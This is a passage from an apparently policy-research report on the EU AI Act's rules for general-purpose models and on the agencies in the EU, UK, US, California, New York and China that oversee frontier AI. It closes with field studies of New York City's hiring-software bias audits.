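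Under the Czech presidency, the Council agreed on its version of the Act in November 2022 and adopted it on December 6, six days after ChatGPT's release. The text applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how in a later legal act. According to Kutterer, this avoided a clash between member states whose views were diverging.

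The Council was attempting what Mahoney and Thelen, in their theory of institutional change, call conversion, the use of existing rules for a new purpose. Within a year it went from exempting general-purpose systems to covering some of them. But each text covered only the risks of putting a system to one of the listed uses, not what a model could do outside them. This is the best evidence of lock-in in the drafting history, because the member states had noticed the new technology and still relied on the old list.

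### Parliament's draft and the final negotiations

Because Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, it had time to respond to ChatGPT. On June 14, 2023, it adopted a draft that imposed duties on providers of foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. These duties applied however a model was used. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. They would also have to test their models throughout development and register them in an EU database.

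Parliament's text still reflected the Act's original focus on uses, putting the new duties in the part about high-risk uses. Kutterer says this led to inconsistencies. Parliament also expanded the list of high-risk uses to include AI systems intended to influence elections and those used by very large social media platforms. Some of the requirements could not be met. For example, providers would have had to achieve an appropriate level of predictability, but Boine and Rolnick considered it impossible to make such models act only in predictable ways. They still thought lawmakers should set the standard and make companies wait until they could meet it.

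The duties in Parliament's text applied to small and large providers alike. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that this would hold back small firms and strengthen the market leaders. It proposed heavier duties only for "systemically important" models, following the precedent of the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes stricter duties on very large online platforms than on small ones.

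Large AI companies also objected. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a position paper that Google apparently wrote in October 2023, argued that a purely use-based approach was a "better fit for the legal structure of the AI Act." It called tiers for the underlying technology "a radical departure from the original approach of the legislation." The lock-in hypothesis predicts this kind of argument, in which a company with an interest in the outcome cites the existing design as a reason not to change it.

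The paper also made a substantive argument against measuring computing power. It said a compute threshold would treat two models trained with the same amount of computation alike, even if only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety tests. The paper preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But performance tests examine the model rather than its use, so Google's fallback position was also model-based. The paper opposed mandatory outside testing and wanted companies to disclose their red-teaming methods but not the results.

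Several member states, including France and Germany, challenged Parliament's approach during the final negotiations. Gstrein and colleagues report that the rules for general-purpose models were among the most controversial points, and that negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

Google asked in its paper for a code of practice for the most advanced models, and the final Act provides for one. But Google failed to confine regulation to high-risk uses or to keep out a compute threshold. Opponents of model rules could cite the Act's use-based design, but they could not use it to block the rules.

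### What the final Act requires of model providers

The final Act gives general-purpose models a chapter of their own. Every provider has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in 2026:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
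- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

Part of the new chapter on models exists to make the older, use-based chapter work. Because model developers must inform other companies, the maker of résumé-screening software can now get some of the information that Boine and Rolnick's hypothetical customers would have lacked.

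Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the definition in Illinois's law, this one sets no threshold for deaths or damage. It is broad enough to include both a model that carries out a cyberattack and one that coaches a human hacker.

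The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second would reach that total in about 29 days. According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), any computation spent on fine-tuning or on generating training data also counts. Carey puts the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at about 25.

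The threshold is a tenth of California's, and it is easier to adjust. A provider whose model passes it can argue that the model carries no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of business users. It can also raise or lower the threshold without a new law, which avoids the weakness in the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds the regulator could apparently only raise.

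Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, shares Sara Hooker's doubts about using training computation to measure risk. The Commission's power to designate smaller models individually partly addresses those doubts. Ebers also says that France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep two European startups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. If so, the threshold reflects industrial policy as well as danger.

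### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not explain how. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until European harmonized standards exist. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

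More than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the Code, including the companies whose models it covers. Carey objects that the Act lets developers help decide which risks from their own models count. He expects them to favor risks they can measure technically. As evidence, he notes that a draft of the Code required providers to consider a selected list of systemic risks but put risks to fundamental rights in a separate list for "potential consideration."

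Protecting people's rights in decisions about jobs, credit and public services was a main aim of the 2021 proposal, but the people writing the most detailed rules on frontier models gave those concerns a lower priority. That fits the independence hypothesis better than transfer, since experience with present harms would have been most useful on the risks that the draft made optional. But this is only a draft, and its writers may have left discrimination to the high-risk chapter because that chapter was supposed to deal with it.

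EU product law has long relied on standards that companies help to write, so the delegation that Carey reasonably worries about is not new. The Code, a temporary substitute for such standards, was new. It let the Commission start applying the model chapter before any standard was ready, whereas the wait for standards helped to delay the high-risk chapter.

### Whether the model chapter fits the law around it

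Writing about the drafts up to June 2023, Boine and Rolnick compared adding rules for general-purpose models to the Act to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole." Their main criticism, that the duties made no sense without an intended purpose, applies fully to the Council's texts but much less to the final Act, which no longer ties the duties for models to the high-risk list and drops the requirement of predictability.

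Ebers criticizes the final version from the opposite direction. He supports risk-based regulation but finds the general-purpose category "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach." In his view, such regulation should address applications rather than the technology itself, and consider both the probability and the severity of harm, as in the Act's own definition of risk. Systemic risk concerns effects on the market or society, and the Act does not list which effects providers must prevent. Ebers thinks guidelines, codes and standards could fix the problem. He acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, but that does not make his argument wrong.

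Kutterer sees no real break with the Act's approach. Systemic risks are by nature not tied to one use, so a law meant to cover serious risks needs a category for them. She also points out that the duties apply to a few developers and benefit the many companies that build on their models.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, likewise describes a workable hybrid of use-based and model-based regulation, arguing that responsibility should follow control. A developer controls the model's training data and built-in safeguards, while a hospital that uses the model controls which patients it affects and whether a doctor checks the result. On this principle, each should have duties that match what it controls, and neither a purely use-based nor a purely model-based law would assign both sets of duties.

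Ebers and Kutterer disagree partly about what "risk-based" means, and frontier oversight does not depend on the answer. Ebers is right that nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster caused by a new model the way an insurer calculates the probability of a car crash. But a regulator that had to produce such a number before acting would be as constrained as the US Environmental Protection Agency was under the 1976 chemicals law.

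A more serious problem is the gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems, which Carey calls a regulatory blind spot. A startup might build an autonomous agent for testing computer security on top of another company's model. If the model carries systemic risk, its developer has the duties in Article 55. But the agent is not on the Act's original high-risk list, so the startup has little more than transparency duties, even though it decides which tools the agent has and how long it can act without approval. The developer must consider risks from the use of its model, but it may know little about this use.

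### Why the duties on models came first

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were drafted before those for general-purpose models but were scheduled to apply later. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules.

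In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would change the schedule. The Commission said that consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can therefore enforce the rules on frontier models 16 months before employers or banks have to comply with the high-risk chapter.

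This fits poorly with the idea that governments should begin with present harms and work up to catastrophic risk. The AI Office cannot learn from cases under the high-risk chapter because there are none. Any practical experience it draws on must come from other areas, such as data protection or the regulation of online platforms. The EU also adopted duties for frontier developers without first spending years regulating hiring software, though a regulator without much practice may struggle to enforce those duties well.

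Because the rules on general-purpose models now apply first, they could also help prepare for the rules on present harms. Developers have had to document their models for other companies since August 2025, so by December 2027 the makers of hiring software should have better information about the models they use than they would have had under the original proposal.

The dates also help estimate *r*, the months a government loses because of unsuitable rules. Slovenia acknowledged the problem in a draft in November 2021, and negotiators agreed on a separate set of model duties in December 2023. That gap of about 25 months is an upper limit, because it includes bargaining that a law written only for frontier models would also have needed. The EU's duties still applied five months before SB 53, which California had written as a separate law, took effect. The use-based draft may even have saved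 time, because lawmakers were already working on a bill when ChatGPT appeared.

They were also lucky that Parliament had not finished its work in 2022, because the EU would then have had to add the model chapter by amending an Act that was already law. Amendments can pass quickly, and the Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But postponing duties is easier to agree on than imposing new ones, so adding the model chapter would probably have taken longer.

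### What the Act reused and what still limits it

The final Act draws on several earlier laws and on research about frontier models. The table shows where its main parts came from.

| Part of the final Act | Where it came from | Effect on frontier oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and reliance on standards | Use-based proposal of 2021 | The AI Office can demand records without first proving a danger |
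| "Placing on the market" as a trigger | EU product law, through the 2021 proposal | The Act's reach before release is uncertain |
| Heavier duties for a top tier | Digital Services Act | The strictest rules affect few companies |
| Right to contest a designation | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | A provider can argue that its model is not a systemic risk |
| Presumption based on training computation | Proposals for regulating frontier models | The Act covers powerful models that have no stated purpose |
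| Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risk | Added during the negotiations | Providers must look for dangers outside the high-risk list |

The Act reused much of the legal framework from the 2021 proposal, but the parts that address catastrophic risk mostly came from elsewhere. According to Kutterer, the compute threshold entered the negotiations late, after researchers had proposed similar thresholds for dangerous models. The EU could have borrowed these ideas without ever drafting rules on hiring. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, conversion (putting existing rules to a new use) failed, and lawmakers then succeeded through layering, by adding a new chapter beside the old one.

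The Act's main limit is still that it depends on a model being placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Yet Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from "development." These two rules are hard to reconcile for a model that is dangerous before it reaches the market.

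A model normally counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. The Act makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission says this does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses an unreleased frontier model to run its own business may therefore have duties under the Act, while one that is only testing it can claim the research exclusion. A developer's engineers may do both in the same week, and in 2026 the status of models still under test came into dispute.

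Unlike a product law, a law on catastrophic risk has no natural reason to wait for the first sale. The FRONTIER Act would cover a developer that has "begun to train" a model above the act's threshold. The EU could add a similar trigger to Article 55 without changing the rules on high-risk uses.

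## Which agencies received frontier oversight and what they brought to it

Enforcing duties on frontier developers requires officials who can understand what the companies send them and, where necessary, test a model themselves. Founding documents and staff lists are the most direct evidence of whether those officials brought anything from work on present harms. The table compares five bodies that oversee or test frontier models in Europe and the United States.

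| Body | Origin | Earlier work | Staff and money | Powers over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024 | AI policy and research funding | More than 140 staff, 71 of them in the two enforcement units (mid-2026) | Can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes; the Commission can fine | Can require access for evaluations since August 2026, but the Act's reach before release is uncertain |
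| UK AI Security Institute | Government taskforce, 2023 | None | £100 million at the start; more than 100 technical staff (2025) | None | By agreement with companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Founded in 2023 within NIST, the federal measurement agency | NIST's work on measurement, cybersecurity and AI risk | $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None | By agreement with companies |
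| California Office of Emergency Services | Existing agency; AI duties since January 2026 | Wildfires, earthquakes and cyber incidents | SB 53 creates no AI office within it | Receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | None under SB 53 |
| New York's DIGIT office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 2026 | The department supervises banks and insurers | First full-time hire in September 2026; the department had 1,390 staff in 2025 | Registers developers and receives reports; the Attorney General brings most cases | No testing power in the act's reporting and disclosure rules |

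Only the UK institute began outside any existing regulator or standards body. The other four belong to older organizations and could inherit different resources from them, ranging from AI specialists to a system for handling emergencies.

### The EU AI Office and the center for online platforms

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The office's head, Lucilla Sioli, previously ran the DG CONNECT directorate that worked on the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The office therefore started with people who knew the law well and had experience writing rules on AI uses, but no experience enforcing them.

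The EU AI Office's total staff is a poor measure of its capacity for frontier oversight, because only two of the six units the European Commission lists enforce the AI Act. Some of the others work on research or on AI in fields such as health. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 employees, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, and two years later it had about that many. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units, one for compliance and one for safety, had 71 people in August 2026, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. For comparison, New York City's consumer department had about 450 employees in 2026.

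Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names three recruits: Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and the research organization RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK institute. None came from an agency that handles discrimination or consumer complaints. Three people are a small sample, but they fit the independence hypothesis, which predicts newly recruited staff.

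The best documentary evidence for transfer in the EU concerns the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission opened in Seville in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act. Its scientists examine the algorithms of the largest platforms to see, for example, whether a video feed recommends harmful material to children. According to the copy of the founding decision in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, the AI Office must work with ECAT on "the evaluation and testing of general-purpose AI models and systems." So when the Commission set up the AI Office, it already planned to use a body built for present harms to oversee frontier models.

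ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which has partly followed that plan. Joint Research Centre teams that advised on drafting the AI Act moved on to AI benchmarks and ways of categorizing general-purpose models. In October of the year after the decision, the Joint Research Centre (2025) published a collection of outside scientists' reports on how to assess such models by their computing power, generality, capability, behavior, reach and risks. This work helps the AI Office decide which models carry systemic risk. It is still quite different from testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and none of these documents describes ECAT's staff running such a test.

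ECAT also had little experience to pass on, since it was only nine months old when the Commission founded the AI Office. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the office offered €9 million for outside technical support in assessing systemic risks and monitoring compliance.

Procedures carried over more clearly than testing skills did. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if needed, and finally require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of continuing the case. Christoph notes that this closely resembles EU competition law. He considers the Digital Services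 Act the nearest precedent for how the office might use its powers, and notes that the team enforcing that act had years of experience in competition cases. Much of what seems to have carried over from present-harm rules therefore predates any rule on algorithms.

The AI Office has a harder technical job than the platform team and fewer people to do it. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills every post planned for 2027, the two enforcement units will have about 111 staff, not all of whom will work on models.

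A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became the office's lead scientific adviser in 2026, more than a year after applications for the job closed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) identifies the panel's chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who coauthored the 2019 article that called the split between near-term and long-term AI research a mistake. His appointment shows that a person can connect the two fields even if no agency has.

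### Why the UK tested Mythos first

The UK separated frontier oversight from the regulation of present harms almost from the beginning. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left most AI harms to existing regulators, such as the data protection authority. The following month, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

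The institute hired people who had built or studied advanced models, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By May 2024, about 13 months after the taskforce's announcement, it had published its first results from testing several leading models. This helps estimate *T*, the time a government needs to build frontier oversight from nothing. The UK acquired testing skill in about a year, though the institute had no legal powers. If a quarter of that work had already been done, the UK would have saved only about three months.

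In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access only to selected organizations. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the British institute had tested the model, while the Commission had held only "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed.

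The British institute probably found it easier to get Anthropic's consent because it already had a testing team and working relationships with developers. Legal authority does not explain the British lead, since the institute cannot compel a company to do anything and the AI Office's powers did not begin until August, so both depended on consent. The Commission had not yet decided whether its cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office or DG CONNECT would receive OpenAI's model. When reporters asked how it would keep such access secure, its spokesman gave no specifics. A company might also hesitate to show a model to a body that will soon be able to fine it, although nothing Anthropic said publicly confirms that motive.

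The gap has since narrowed. Virkkunen told Parliament that providers would have to grant access where necessary once the office's powers took effect. Anthropic had proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but the two sides spent months arguing over its scope. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that White House restrictions on foreign access further complicated the talks. On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

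ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version, and one unnamed source cited by Business Standard said the British institute didn't either. If the source is right, the UK's advantage shrank partly because its own access got worse. Washington's restrictions also show that access can depend on a third government, however capable the testers are.

The EU's breakthrough is little evidence of whether experience with present-harm rules carries over to frontier oversight, because ENISA's expertise is in protecting computer networks. It is also unclear whether the AI Act's new powers made a difference, since the Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement." In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a developer. Such regular access would matter more than permission to test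 one model five months after its preview.

### NIST's framework and its testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inherited more. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and has no power to punish companies. NIST had already studied a present harm in detail. In 2019 it tested face recognition programs and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to falsely match two Asian or African American people than two white people.

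In January 2023 it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that Congress had requested. The framework divides the management of AI risk into four functions:

- govern, which means assigning responsibility and setting policies;
- map, which means working out where and how a system could do harm;
- measure, which means testing and tracking those risks;
- manage, which means deciding which risks to treat and acting on them.

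NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers fairness and privacy as well as safety and security, and a bank could use it to check a lending program. In July 2024, NIST published a companion document on generative AI that extended the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) to twelve risks, including harmful bias and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST therefore applied a method it had first used for ordinary AI systems to a catastrophic risk.

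Elham Tabassi, who led the work on the framework, also moved to the AI Safety Institute, becoming its first chief technology officer in 2024. Her appointment meets the first condition for transfer more clearly than anything in the EU's founding documents. But the institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from research on controlling advanced AI, and the institute wrote separate guidance on how developers should prevent the misuse of their most capable models. The framework's advice to measure risks is sensible for a frontier developer, but it does not include a method for finding out whether a model could design a pathogen.

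NIST's case also fits the definition of transfer only loosely, because its AI Risk Management Framework was never a present-harm rule. Companies did not have to follow it, and NIST never brought an enforcement action under it. The US AI Safety Institute, housed within NIST, inherited a reputation for careful measurement and a habit of working with companies, both built over decades in other fields. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so they depended on the companies' trust in the testers, much as British access did.

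The Trump administration later separated the two kinds of work. In June 2025 it renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a mission centered on standards, national security and American competitiveness. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the risk framework, but gave CAISI a larger role in evaluating frontier models for security risks. Frontier model testing could evidently continue without those present-harm parts of the framework, though it may have needed them to get started.

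### Why California and New York chose different agencies

When California passed SB 53, it had agencies that regulated present AI harms. Its privacy agency and its civil rights department both completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and both could have claimed some expertise in AI. The legislature gave neither a role in supervising frontier developers. It had developers report to the Office of Emergency Services and left lawsuits to the Attorney General.

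SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 instead divides the work among existing agencies. According to Mondaq, the emergency office also takes incident reports from the public and must publish an annual summary starting in 2027. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature.

California's choice makes sense if the state mainly wants someone to act quickly on a warning. The emergency office already coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and it houses the state's cybersecurity center. It is less suited to judging whether a developer's account of a dangerous model is complete. The Attorney General's office has long experience with privacy and consumer cases, so the state may draw on capacity from present-harm work later, when it sues. California's choice of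 the agency that sees the reports first supports the independence hypothesis.

New York changed which agency would oversee frontier developers before it finalized the RAISE Act. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version that passed in June 2025 would have given the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. It also required an annual independent audit. The final version sends reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the change brought the act into line with California's. Matching California explains why a state office receives the reports, but not why New York chose a financial regulator, since California had picked an emergency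 agency.

The New York Department of Financial Services was formed in 2011 from the state's insurance and banking departments, and by September 2025 it already oversaw more than 3,000 institutions on a budget of about $361 million, according to Insurance Journal. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the RAISE Act extended the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance.

The department had also told insurers, in a 2024 circular, to check that AI used to set prices or accept customers did not discriminate unfairly. When the governor signed the RAISE Act, the department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, mentioned its record of writing AI rules for financial companies, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. New York gave the department frontier oversight after this work, though the work may not have been the reason.

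Staffing provides better evidence. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had one full-time employee in September 2026, Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act. This meets the first condition for transfer if some of them had worked on the insurance rules, but if they came mainly from cybersecurity, New York reused a different kind of expertise.

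Since 2017 the department has required financial companies to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and the RAISE Act gives frontier developers the same deadline. The match cannot be a result of giving the department oversight, because the June 2025 version of the act already had the 72-hour deadline, before the department had any role in it.

The methods that did come from the department resemble those of financial supervision. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, requires large frontier developers to pay proportional shares of the cost of their own supervision, as banks and insurers in New York do. It also bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, which would be familiar to a bank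 supervisor. It need not describe what a model can do, so the requirement is less like a license than it sounds.

DIGIT can receive incident reports and risk summaries, pass them to other agencies and recommend changes to the law in an annual report. After notice and a hearing, it can also act against a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement. Governor Kathy Hochul has said she may seek stronger measures, including emergency mechanisms to shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register* (2026).

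The department has built expertise in an unfamiliar technology before. The head of the New York State Department of Financial Services testified to the legislature in 2026 that, under her leadership, its virtual currency team had tripled in size, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. This is her own account of her record, but it suggests that a capable regulator can enter a new field by hiring specialists and giving them cases. Cryptocurrency supervision is unrelated to AI harms, so if DIGIT succeeds, that might be due more to the department's general competence than to its AI rules.

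New York may also combine the two kinds of work in one office. Hochul's January 2026 proposal would have DIGIT enforce a set of state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The National Law Review lists online safety, algorithmic pricing and chatbots among the subjects the office would coordinate. DIGIT's specialists could then learn from both kinds of case at once. But its frontier duties and its wider remit are equally new, so it has no earlier capacity to transfer from one to the other.

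### China's algorithm registry

China is the clearest example of a government reusing a tool from one AI rule in the next. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, created a national registry under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Companies had to file information about any algorithm that could influence public opinion and assess its security risks. The same rules restricted unfair price discrimination and required platforms to protect workers whose orders and pay are set by an algorithm. These workers are in a similar position to the delivery workers in New York City's case against DoorDash.

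The regulator then extended the registry twice. Rules on "deep synthesis" (generated or altered images, audio, video and text) added those services in January 2023. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, added chatbots and similar services. Neither the companies nor the officials had to learn a new system each time.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that this series of narrow rules lets Chinese officials build knowledge and regulatory capacity. He compares reusable tools such as the registry to scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to write. His analysis applies the transfer argument to a real government. Sheehan also stresses that controlling information is a central aim of all three sets of rules, which affects what officials have learned from them.

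The speed of the third step seems to support him. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the rules took effect four months later. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. But the Chinese regulator could issue rules without taking a bill through a parliament, so it would probably have been faster even without a registry.

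It is harder to see how the registry helps prepare for catastrophic risk. A company must usually pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public in China. Guidance from the country's national cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The risks include subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not the ability to attack a computer network. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass every question, as long as its answers are polite and avoid forbidden subjects.

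Since 2025, Chinese work on frontier safety has developed largely outside the registry. The standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the help AI could give with weapons, but it is guidance and does not require any filings. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, is a network of universities and research institutes and has no regulatory powers. There is little public evidence that officials have used registry filings to look for dangerous capabilities, but the published entries are short, and officials may do more with the full filings than outsiders can see.

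The registry does give the government a list of companies to ask. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing process. Adding a test for hacking ability to that process would be easier than creating a new process, and the regulator could refuse to approve a service that failed. That power is closer to the US Food and Drug Administration's control over market entry than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

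Review at the filing stage would still come too late for some dangers. China's generative AI rules exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without filing anything. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness because it depends on a model being placed on the market. China's gap may come partly from the registry's origins in regulating recommendation algorithms, which influence nobody until people use them. If so, the clearest example of present-harm regulation being reused for frontier AI also shows that early design choices can limit later oversight to some extent.

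### What would have happened without the earlier agencies

The UK built a competent team for testing frontier models with almost no prior experience of regulating AI harms, so a government does not need that experience to build one. Whether the experience helps is much harder to test, and comparing agencies cannot settle it.

The governments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether earlier regulation helped. Google DeepMind is based in London, which gave the British institute a supply of specialists that Brussels lacked. China's regulator answers to a government that can order companies to cooperate. Without ECAT, the EU might have built a weaker AI Office, or it might have spent the same money on more testers. Neither possibility can be tested, because there is no comparable EU without the Digital Services Act.

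Governments also choose agencies partly for their existing strengths. If DIGIT turns out to be good at questioning developers, that may be because New York gave the task to a department that was already good at questioning banks. A simple comparison would then make the department's AI rules look like the source of a skill the department had before it wrote them.

California and New York could provide a better comparison from January 2027. Their laws have the same thresholds and cover mostly the same companies, but California's reports go to an emergency agency and New York's go to a regulator with experience of AI rules. If a developer sent both states the same vague account of an incident and only New York asked for more, that would be some evidence that the choice of agency matters. But New York also has a dedicated office, fees from developers and a university center to call on, so researchers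 would need to know who wrote the follow-up questions and where that person had learned to ask them.

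## Field studies of AI audits

Present-harm rules can also build capacity outside government, in firms that learn to audit AI systems. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so its Local Law 144 has the longest public record. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and state auditors have checked how well the city enforces the law. Their findings are relevant to *s*, the share of frontier oversight already built, and *r*, the months lost to unsuitable rules.

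### What a bias audit computes

The auditor first works out how often the hiring tool selects people from each group. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate to get the group's impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women. The ratio for men is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, and the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor makes the same calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

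Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer in the example could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating the law. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in court, so employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them.

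### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They then verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

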